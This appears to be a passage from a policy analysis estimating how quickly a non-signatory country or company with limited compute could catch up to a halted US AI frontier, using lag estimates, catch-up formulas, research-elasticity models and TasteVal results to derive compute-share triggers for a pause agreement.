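| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using the ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| The same article, using Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |

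Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months older. On a public mathematics test CAISI ran, it scored 97%, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, and 46% against 79% on a largely private test of abstract reasoning. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how it would do on new problems.

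Kimi K3 shows a similar pattern. Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks included none on computer security, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, the model was behind an OpenAI model that was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at hacking tasks. If signers fear particular dangerous abilities, they need to know the lag in those abilities, which may be longer than the headline figure.

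Some sources report a gap in performance rather than a lag in time. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the US-China gap in benchmark performance had shrunk to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Converting 6% into months requires knowing how fast each side is improving.

Lags measured in months have the same problem because they depend on the leader's speed, so a short lag can mean that the leader has been moving fast. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An eight-point gap would be a lag of seven months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. This may be part of why the longest lag dates from the spring of 2024,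 just as progress was speeding up, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In early 2026, open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, trailed by eight points but only four months.

Measuring the lead by public models also understates it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The halted frontier would include any unreleased models the signers had when they stopped, so the lead might be a month or two longer than the published figures.

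### What a lag behind a moving leader reveals

A follower with a steady lag is moving as fast as the leader. How quickly it would catch up after a halt depends on how much of that speed comes from copying, which the lag does not reveal. A follower that did all its own research and one that copied nearly everything could both trail by seven months for years. If the leader then stopped, the first would need seven months to catch up and the second would need well over a year.

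The record suggests that a and d change over time. In the model, the steady lag is (1 − a/v) ÷ d, so the lag should grow if the leader speeds up and nothing else changes. The speed of American progress roughly doubled in 2024, yet the lag fell from 14 months to between four and eight months on most estimates. Chinese companies must have become better at research, at copying or at both. A catch-up time calculated from last year's behaviour could be out of date by the time a pause begins.

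Gan's formula needs the time the follower would take to close the gap at its present speed. The usual backward-looking lag equals that time only if both sides move equally fast, and recently they haven't. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its release, about twice the backward-looking lag. An older example is GPT-4, which Chinese companies took 14 months to pass while the American frontier was advancing slowly. This is perhaps the closest recorded case to chasing a frontier that has stopped.

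The next table applies the constant-speed formula to several starting points. All figures are in months.

| Time to close the gap at present speed | No diffusion | Half from diffusion | 80% from diffusion | 90% from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| 11 | 11 | 15 | 22 | 28 |

Possible catch-up times range from six weeks to more than two years. The shortest are based on an index that heavily weights short programming tasks, and they are hard to reconcile with the results on private tests. Epoch AI's average of seven months and CAISI's eight are better starting points. If copying supplies between half and 80% of China's progress, the catch-up time from those starting points is 10 to 16 months, or somewhat less if China's supply of chips keeps growing. The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year falls within that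 range. A cautious signer would plan for the lower end, since a holdout that has learned to do more of its own research will catch up faster than its past progress suggests.

Better evidence may come soon. In November 2026, the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures are delaying new flagship models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall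 behind* (2026) says the lag could grow to nine months.

The results will be hard to interpret because the measures restrict chips and copying at the same time. If diffusion has halved, the gap will take about 13 months to get halfway to its new size, according to the model, so the full effect on the lag won't be visible before 2028. But if Chinese companies keep releasing competitive models after losing much of their access, they are probably less dependent on copying than the AI Futures Project assumed, and would catch a halted leader in less than a year.

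## How far a holdout with little compute could go beyond the frontier

Once a holdout has passed the signers' best models, it has nobody left to copy and can advance only as fast as its own experiments, staff and AI researchers allow. Signers who fear a dangerous capability more than the loss of their lead need to know that speed, because the capability may lie beyond the level where they stopped.

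### The standard model of research

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI. If A is the quality of the methods and E is the compute spent on experiments, then

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ is the research elasticity, which Gan set at one half. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is also one half, the methods improve half as fast once they are four times better.

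Steady progress in this model requires ever more compute, to make up for ideas getting harder. If compute stays fixed, the equation gives

A after t years = A today × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that λ ÷ β is about 0.95 at OpenAI, so an elasticity of one half implies a β of about 0.53. The table uses these values and assumes that a leading laboratory's methods are improving threefold a year when the pause begins.

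| Improvement in methods | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory, compute keeps growing | 3× | 27× | 240× | 59,000× |
| Same laboratory, compute fixed | 2.4× | 6.8× | 13× | 38× |
| A thirtieth of its compute, fixed | 1.2× | 1.7× | 2.2× | 3.9× |

On these assumptions, a small project without new chips would hardly advance. But the table leaves out AI systems that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes them through a feedback loop: better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better methods. The paper calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without more staff or chips. This happens when a 1% improvement in methods speeds up further improvement by more than 1%.

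A holdout under a chip ban is in that position, since its research can speed up only if its own AI makes it faster. The paper calculates that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. It estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the gain has been rising recently. So the condition did not seem to hold in September 2026, but it might soon.

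Even a self-sustaining acceleration would be slower with fewer chips. In this model, a project with a thirtieth of another's compute works 30^λ times more slowly at every level of AI, so it takes 30^λ times as long to get from one level to any higher one. This holds whether research is speeding up or slowing down, as long as neither project adds chips.

| Shortfall in compute | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.67 |
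|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times less | 2 times as long | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 30 times less | 2.8 times | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 200 times less | 4.9 times | 14 times | 34 times |

If a leading laboratory could go from automated research to superintelligence in one year, a project with a thirtieth of its compute might need three to ten years. Nobody has measured the effect of compute on research speed well enough to narrow that range much.

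### What slower compute growth does to AI's abilities

Whitfill and colleagues extend the research model from methods to what AI can do. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

1. The time horizon Y depends on methods multiplied by training compute, so Y = F(A × C).
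2. When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E.
3. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Both the horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates, which implies that ε is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

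To check this, the researchers looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share methods. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. Their estimate of ε is 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains levelled off slightly at the top of the range, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

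They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can do them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Some assumptions affect the delays more than others. If human researchers also contribute to methods, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% rather than 50%. If the levelling off at the top is real, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

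The forecast dates from November 2025, before this year's faster progress, so the delays it predicts are more useful than the dates. The model also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out the possibility that AI systems doing research could drive progress on fixed hardware, as the paper acknowledges. The forecast is good evidence that a shortage of chips would slow a holdout that works as laboratories did until 2025, but signers cannot use it to predict what happens once AI does the research.

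### Plan A's estimate for a small project

The fullest attempt to answer that question is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To judge whether the deal would be safe, the forecasters had to estimate how far a secret project could get with the compute that escaped monitoring.

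Their method combines a model of how much compute a secret project would have with a model of how fast AI would improve with it. They give an 80% chance that a well-prepared Chinese effort would start with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of it. The secret project in the scenario's branch has around 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of a world total of 200 million. About half of the world total was going to AI research.

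*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the second model, which is older. It extrapolates METR's time horizon to the point where AI could replace a project's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best human researcher's research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help. Simulations with different inputs range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until the project gets more compute. The forecasters say that only some of their inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

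The small project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. A reader who worked through the branch estimated that the project would reach top-expert-level AI, which matches the best human experts at virtually every mental task, in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, also puts the time to an intelligence explosion at "somewhere north of a decade" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

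In the comments under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040. That estimate is of little use for judging an open holdout, because it accounts for the chance that someone discovers the project and stops it.

### Why one year of work might take ten

The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and in the version of the scenario where everyone keeps racing, superintelligence arrives in 2031. A reader who worked out these dates was baffled that a rival would need more than ten years to do the last year's work, especially when the plan makes everyone else's research public.

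One of the authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the secret project has about 30 times less of it than leading laboratories had before the deal. As for public research, the plan deliberately holds back new methods and lets the monitored laboratories advance mainly by adding chips, because chips don't leak the way methods do.

Rough arithmetic partly supports the reply. In an ordinary year, a leading laboratory might make its methods three times better and its training runs four times larger, a 12-fold gain. A project with a fixed stock of chips has to get the whole 12-fold gain from better methods. With a thirtieth of the laboratory's compute and the values used in the first table, that would take 26 years. It would take about ten years if AI made the project's research two and a half times as fast, and less than three if AI made it ten times as fast. The decade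 in Plan A therefore depends on AI making the small project's research no more than about two and a half times as fast.

This is presumably why one of the authors wrote that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts once AI has fully automated coding, or later. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before that point. The author thinks the outlook is very good with that start, and an earlier one would be better still. A conditional pause could easily start too late, because development continues until enough states have joined.

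People close to the project have made other guesses. In a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project, one contributor thought that heavy limits on the world's chip supply might gain 15 to 30 years even if research on methods continued. One author imagined a secret project with 100,000 GPUs whose methods were 10 to 100 times better in 2040 than in 2030. The project would then be a few years from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence would probably follow a few years later. The first table gives less than a fourfold improvement over a decade, so this author must expect either that AI will do much of the research or that the elasticity is lower.

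The secret project in Plan A also has a smaller share of the world's compute than any trigger under discussion would leave outside the pause. A 99% trigger today would leave out 500,000 H100-equivalents, the same number as in the scenario. But the industry is smaller now than it would be in 2029, so that is only 15 to 20 times less than OpenAI probably has. An open holdout could also hire staff, run AI agents and add chips without worrying about being caught. On the other hand, a pause would stop most new research in the signing countries, so a holdout would have less to copy than Plan A's secret project. Even so, the estimate of a decade doesn't justify leaving 5% of the world's compute outside, let alone 20%.

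### AI that chooses experiments better

If research taste improves fast enough, a shortage of chips matters less. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of research taste directly, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The AI being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, did the programming. Each run had 40 hours on a single H100.

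The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who had the same budget and coding agent. The best attempt on each task became the standard. The score is how much less computing time the AI needed to reach a given result.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% range 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time as the best human. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The leading models' score doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then.

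A score of two means reaching the same result in half the time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that this differs from reaching it in the same time on half the hardware, because extra time lets a researcher learn from one experiment before designing the next, whereas extra chips only let more experiments run at once. For a holdout, this makes good taste worth more than the score suggests. If the research elasticity is one half, a holdout would need four times as many chips to double its research speed by adding chips.

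The three-month doubling time comes from leading laboratories, which release better models every few months and keep adding chips. A holdout would have to produce each better model itself. If it worked 5.5 times more slowly, as a project with a thirtieth of the compute would at an elasticity of one half, its first doubling would take about 16 months. Better taste would then speed up the next doubling, but new ideas would be harder to find, which would slow it down. The table below shows how much the outcome depends on which effect is stronger, assuming that doubling taste doubles research speed.

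| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until research is 8 times as fast | Time until research is 64 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Twice as much | 4.1 years | 8.2 years |
| 3 times as much | 6.5 years | 28 years |

At eight times its original speed, the holdout would be working faster than the leading laboratory was when the pause began. In the first two rows, each doubling also comes sooner than the last, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. In its model, too, this depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find.

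Jaffe and Sherburn used their result in that model. With the inputs that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, chose in August 2026, a taste-only singularity occurred in 51% of simulations. With TasteVal's faster rate, it occurred in 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These dates are for a leading project with growing compute, not for a holdout, and the researchers call them naive extrapolations. But the change suggests that Plan A's decade might shrink a lot if someone recalculated it the same way.

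They also applied their result to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which had left out taste. If AI ran the whole laboratory, the acceleration would be self-sustaining across most of the plausible range of inputs. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. A holdout that still needs its human staff is therefore much less likely to accelerate on its own.

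### Why TasteVal may overstate the danger

The test does not cover choosing which problems are worth solving, and its tasks have quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the scores of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The AI was also worse than the best human experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

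The quality of the AI's final result, regardless of how quickly the AI reached it, has improved much more slowly. It has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up. AI's speed at matching an expert's result is improving much faster than its ability to beat that result. A holdout working beyond the frontier would need to beat known results.

The AI also didn't invent any new techniques. The researchers had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. Many combined or modified published techniques, especially in the more efficient runs, but none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also found none. The human experts invented nothing in these tasks either, so the result may partly reflect the short budget. Jaffe and Sherburn think progress could slow if further gains require deeper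 ideas.

The test could understate what AI can do, because a run with Opus 5.5 cost only $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert, and the researchers made little effort to get the best out of the models. When they made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its score rose by an estimated 38%, though the true effect could be zero. A holdout with plenty of chips for running AI but too few for large experiments might use its chips to let models think for longer.

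### A method that needs far less hardware

TasteVal concerns faster progress with the current approach to AI. Another worry is that someone finds a new way of learning so efficient that a small stock of chips is enough for superintelligence.

The human brain is the main reason to take seriously the idea that a holdout with little compute could go well beyond the frontier. On one common estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100. At that speed, it performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, which 500,000 H100s could do in under an hour and a half. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and the thirty-year total leaves out what evolution contributed before birth. But the comparison suggests that today's AI methods are far from the most efficient possible.

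A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion argued that limits on large data centres might fail because, if researchers can still publish freely, someone will probably discover a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader therefore wants governments to restrict publishing and sharing such research, as well as the use of chips. Alexander shares part of this concern. He writes that once anyone can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university has, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make this kind of deal.

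Defenders of Plan A think a sudden breakthrough is unlikely. One pointed out that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have rarely happened. People have long tried to imitate the brain without success, which suggests that it is hard. Another participant estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large scale, in line with the work by Gundlach and colleagues.

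The historical argument assumes that the search continues at about the same intensity, and the defender who made it would worry more if there were reasons to expect a bigger effort. AI agents could make the effort bigger, because a holdout with 500,000 H100-equivalents could run a very large number of them to look for ideas that need only small experiments. TasteVal found no inventions on tasks of this size. That is mildly reassuring about the models of late 2026, but it is little evidence about the models a holdout might have in 2029.

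A lower outside share would only partly reduce this risk. A holdout with very few chips could discover the new method, and so could a university inside a signing country. If the method needed only a few thousand chips, even a 99.9% trigger would leave more than enough chips outside the pause.

### What each side would have to show

People who think a small stock of chips is safe would have to show that limited compute slows research done by AI as much as the model predicts. A laboratory could test this by giving the same AI researchers clusters of different sizes, the smallest with one-thirtieth the compute of the largest, and comparing how long they take to reach the same result on each. If the smallest cluster takes at least five times as long as the largest, and the gap does not close as the AI gets better, Plan A's estimate would be much easier to believe. The test would have to run for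 months, because ideas may get harder to find over time.

People who think a small stock of compute is dangerous would have to show that the gains in TasteVal continue on messier and larger problems, including the choice of what to work on. They would also have to show that each doubling of taste takes less than twice as much research as the last, since otherwise there is no acceleration. The clearest evidence for the argument about new methods would be a model that was trained with a hundredth of the usual compute and matched a leading model across a broad range of private tests, without copying its answers.

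For a short pause, signers may not need to wait for these results. In the TasteVal calculation, the holdout with a thirtieth of the leading laboratory's compute needs more than two years to pass the laboratory's old research speed, even if ideas get no harder to find. Barring a breakthrough, a one-year pause would probably end before that happened. After five years, the same holdout might have made little progress or might have automated its research completely, and present evidence rules out neither.

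## Turning a safe number of months into a percentage of compute

A holdout with more chips does more research of its own, so it reaches the halted frontier sooner. Signers who know how many months they need can therefore work out how much compute they can leave outside the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* contains the catch-up formula but does not use it to calculate that amount. The calculation below does so as an illustration, and its result depends on guesses about the inputs.

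### Running the catch-up formula backwards

Gan's formula for the catch-up time is T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the halt and d is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time give u = 3.92 and d = 0.133.

The reference follower is the follower with those numbers. Let k be a holdout's compute divided by the reference follower's compute, and let λ be the research elasticity.

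1. The holdout's own research is k^λ times as fast as the reference follower's.
2. If the holdout starts with the same gap and copies at the same rate, its ratio of copying to own research is u ÷ k^λ.
3. Its catch-up time is therefore ln(1 + u ÷ k^λ) ÷ d.
4. Signers want this to be at least T months. Solving for k gives the most compute the holdout may have:

k = (u ÷ (exp(dT) − 1))^(1/λ)

Suppose signers need 18 months and λ is one half. Then exp(dT) is 10.9. Subtracting 1 gives 9.9, and 3.92 ÷ 9.9 is 0.395. Squaring that gives 0.156, so the holdout may have about 16% of the reference follower's compute.

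Turning this into a share of the world's compute requires a figure for the share held by the reference follower, China. The table uses 15%. China probably has only 6% to 10% now, but it had roughly 15% for much of the time it was trailing the United States by several months.

| Months needed | Holdout's compute relative to the reference follower | Largest outside share | Trigger required |
|---|---|---|---|
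| 9 | 2.9 | 43% | 57% |
| 12 | 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 15 | 0.38 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 18 | 0.16 | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| 24 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 36 | 0.001 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Beyond a year, each additional month cuts the tolerable share of compute by about a quarter. The share falls this quickly because a holdout closes most of the gap by copying, which requires no chips in this model. Only the last part depends on the holdout's own research, so signers have to remove a great deal of compute to make that part take much longer.

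The same formula gives the time available under a given trigger, which is about 11 months at 80%, 13 at 90%, 15 at 95% and 21 at 99%. Moving from 80% to 95% removes three quarters of the outside compute but adds only four months. These times include the signers' response time. If they need four months to respond, the pause can last about seven months with an 80% trigger and about 11 with a 95% trigger.

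The formula treats the holdout's own research speed as constant. Gan's fuller equations let the follower's compute keep growing, and with the same scaling they give 11 months for 80%, 15 for 95% and between 19 and 20 for 99%. The simplification therefore matters little for large holdouts, though it makes very high triggers look slightly better than they are.

### An estimate that starts from the leader's compute

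The table above starts from what China has done with its chips. The calculation can also start from what the leader can do with its own. Gan calculated catch-up times for followers whose own research speed is closer to the leader's. In all but the last case, Gan raised the follower's own research and lowered its diffusion, so that it still trailed by six months and still moved at the same speed when the leader stopped. In the last case, the follower has the leader's full research capacity and copies nothing.

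If the elasticity is one half, a follower's relative compute is the square of its relative speed. A follower with a fraction r of the signers' compute has r ÷ (1 + r) of the world's total. The third and fourth columns below come from these two conversions, and the other columns are Gan's.

| Own research relative to the leader's | Diffusion's share of progress | Compute relative to the leader's | Share of world compute | Catch-up time in months | If it starts a year into the pause | If it starts two years in |
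|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 7% | 7% | 9.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 18% | 15% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 50% | 33% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

At an 80% trigger, the holdout has a quarter of the signers' compute and half their research speed. That falls between the table's third and fourth rows, at about seven months. At a 95% trigger, it has about a nineteenth of their compute and 23% of their speed, which gives roughly ten months. The table doesn't cover a 99% trigger, but the same equations give about 13 months.

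| Trigger | Starting from China's record | Starting from the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 13 months | 8 months |
| 95% | 15 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 21 months | 13 months |

The two estimates differ more when expressed as shares of compute. If signers need 12 months, they can leave 15% of the world's compute outside the pause on the China-based estimate, but only 1.7% on the leader-based one.

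Late starts are also more dangerous when the holdout has more compute. With 20% of the world's compute, a project that began a year into the pause would catch up in about four months, which is no longer than the response time. With 5%, it would take just under seven months. Both figures assume that the holdout's compute keeps doubling every six months, which a ban on chip sales would be meant to prevent.

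### Why the two estimates disagree

The two estimates disagree mainly about how well a holdout uses its chips. A country with 15% of the world's compute has about 18% as much as everyone else combined. At an elasticity of one half, its research should be 42% as fast as the leader's. But the research of Gan's fitted follower is only 13% as fast, which is the speed expected with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The China-based estimate therefore implies that about nine tenths of China's compute contributes nothing to its most capable AI.

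Some of that is plausible, since China's chips are split among many companies and the software for Chinese-made ones is immature. But American companies don't pool their chips either. Even a single company with a tenth of the leader's compute should have about 32% of the leader's research speed, more than twice the fitted follower's.

A higher elasticity could explain the rest of the difference between the two estimates. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, a follower with 13% of the leader's speed would have 13% of the leader's compute, or about 12% of the world's total. The two estimates of how much compute a 12-month requirement allows would then be nearly equal.

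The estimates also treat copying differently. The leader-based estimate assumes that a holdout doing more of its own research copies less, because otherwise it would not have been six months behind. But a holdout that suddenly pooled its chips would have no reason to stop copying, so this estimate isn't the worst case. If the holdout used its compute as well as the leader does and kept copying at the old rate, the constant-speed formula gives about five months for an 80% trigger and nine for a 95% trigger.

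The China-based estimate seems more accurate if the holdouts are a group of companies that carry on much as before, but the leader-based estimate is safer to use if the holdout is a government that treats the pause as its chance to get ahead. A signer can't know in advance which kind of holdout it will face, and the start of a pause might turn one kind into the other.

### Changing one input at a time

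The next table starts from the China-based estimate and changes a single input in each row.

| Change | 80% trigger | 95% trigger | 99% trigger | Largest outside share for 12 months | For 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 15 | 21 | 15% | 2.4% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 10 | 19 | 31 | 15% | 5.9% |
| Elasticity of 0.2 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 15% | 0.1% |
| China's share is 8%, not 15% | 9 | 13 | 19 | 8% | 1.3% |
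| Lag of four months, not six | 7 | 10 | 14 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion at half the rate | 15 | 22 | 32 | 39% | 11% |
| Four equal, separate holdouts | 15 | 20 | 26 | 60% | 9.4% |
| Ten times as much compute in one project | 5 | 9 | 13 | 1.5% | 0.2% |

**Pooling** more of the outside chips into one project shortens the catch-up time more than any other change in the table. The tenfold increase corresponds to a country's largest project going from a fifteenth of the country's chips to two thirds. The tolerable share then falls tenfold, however many months the signers need, because the project's research speed depends on its own chips and not on unused chips elsewhere in the country.

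Splitting the outside compute among separate holdouts makes them take longer to catch up. Four holdouts with 5% each take as long as a single holdout with 5%, so if the compute is split this way, an 80% trigger is as good as a 95% trigger. This holds only if the four are separate in practice. If one of them releases the weights of its best model, the other three can start from it, and if they also rent each other chips, they are close to being a single holdout with 20%. Signers should probably count holdouts as separate only if they have a reason not to help each other.

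**The lag.** If copying still supplies 80% of the holdout's progress, as the four-month row assumes, a four-month lag shortens the reference catch-up time from 12 months to eight. This alone cuts the tolerable share for a 12-month requirement from 15% to 2.4%. Four months is realistic, since it is the low end of the AI Futures Project's range and the average lag Epoch AI finds for open-weight models since January. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index a day after its July release. If the lag were seven months, the average Epoch AI reports for Chinese models since 2023, all the times in the first row would be a sixth longer.

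A shorter lag matters much less if the holdout relies more on copying. With a lag of four months and a catch-up time still at 12 months, the three triggers would give 11, 14 and 18 months. Signers need to know the catch-up time, and the lag is only a rough guide to it.

Gan's equations also show that a longer lead can make up for a holdout having more compute. Suppose the holdout copies nothing and signers want just under seven months before it catches up. They would need a lead of 11.6 months over a holdout with as much compute as they have, 7.3 months over one with half as much, and 4.9 months over one with a quarter.

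Halving diffusion (the rate of copying) more than doubles the tolerable share of compute for a 12-month requirement and makes it almost five times as large for an 18-month one. Better security at the signers' laboratories could therefore let a pause begin with lower participation. At an 80% trigger, halving diffusion adds about as much time as raising the trigger to 95%. Signers may find halving diffusion easier because it doesn't require another country to agree, but nobody knows how to tell whether diffusion has halved.

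Changing the elasticity does not affect the 12-month share, because the calculation starts with a follower that has 15% of the world's compute and takes 12 months. The elasticity matters more the further the signers' requirement is from 12 months. At an 18-month requirement, the tolerable share is 0.1% with an elasticity of 0.2 and 5.9% with an elasticity of 1, a difference of about fortyfold.

The low value comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which fits a simple economic model to measures of AI research output and gives labour an elasticity of 0.8. In a model where the two elasticities add up to one, that leaves 0.2 for compute. The paper describes the field as a whole and lists how much compute went into AI research as an important open question, so 0.2 is better treated as a pessimistic case than a measurement. If 0.2 were right, withholding chips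 would be a weak way to slow a holdout, and even a 99% trigger would give only about two months more than a 95% one.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate what happens to AI progress when compute grows more slowly. Turning months into a percentage of compute depends instead on how much slower research is in a project with fewer chips, which their work cannot settle.

### What the calculation leaves out

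In the formula, a holdout copies at the same rate however few chips it has. In practice, copying takes compute, because a developer must train a model on a rival's answers or test a published method before it gains anything. As an extreme alternative, suppose less compute slows copying exactly as much as it slows research. The ratio u then stays at 3.92, and the catch-up time becomes 12 months divided by the square root of k.

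| Trigger | Copying takes no compute | Copying slows as much as research |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 10 months |
| 95% | 15 months | 21 months |
| 99% | 21 months | 46 months |

For an 18-month requirement, this would raise the tolerable share from 2.4% to 6.7%. The right share is probably between the two columns, and closer to the first for any holdout large enough to affect a percentage trigger. A single project with 1% of the world's compute could complete a frontier-sized training run in about six months, and copying someone else's model takes several times less compute. For holdouts with less than about 0.1%, the second column becomes more plausible.

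AI that speeds up research lowers the tolerable share. At an elasticity of one half, a holdout whose research runs twice as fast on the same chips needs only a quarter as many to match its original pace, so a tolerable share of 15% becomes 3.8%. Jaffe and Sherburn got a 38% improvement by making Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer, which added 53% to the total cost. If the improvement were real, applied to all of a holdout's research and worked like having 1.38 times as many chips, the tolerable share would fall by about 28%.

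How far this can go depends on whether AI workers can make up for missing experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from data on AI laboratories and got opposite answers from two models. In the main model, compute and research labour are strong substitutes, so more AI workers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so more workers achieve little without more compute. The paper says its data are limited, especially on research compute and wages.

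Labor and compute may be closer to substitutes while a holdout is catching up to a stopped frontier, because the holdout doesn't need ever larger experiments to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Once it passes the frontier, they seem more likely to be complements. In either case, AI workers also run on chips, so adding them uses some of the holdout's compute.

The calculation also covers only the time a holdout needs to reach the halted frontier. A signer who fears a capability beyond the frontier would have to add the time the holdout needs to get from there to that capability, and one who fears a capability below it would have to subtract the time between the two. The tables don't help with either adjustment.

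### Choosing a share under uncertainty

A signer could still use the formula to choose a trigger if it treats the inputs as uncertain. One way to do this takes five steps.

1. Add the response time to the planned length of the pause.
2. Take the pessimistic case for anything the holdout can decide for itself, above all whether to pool its chips. Past behaviour says little about that decision, because the pause itself could change it. In the formula, a tenfold increase in pooling divides the tolerable share by ten.
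3. State an acceptable chance of failure, meaning the chance that the holdout catches up too early, and lengthen the required time accordingly. Suppose signers think there are two chances in three that the true catch-up time is within a factor of 1.5 of their estimate. They then have to multiply the months they need by 1.5 for a 16% chance of failure, by 1.95 for a 5% chance and by 2.6 for a 1% chance.
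4. Put the longer time into the formula to get the largest outside share.
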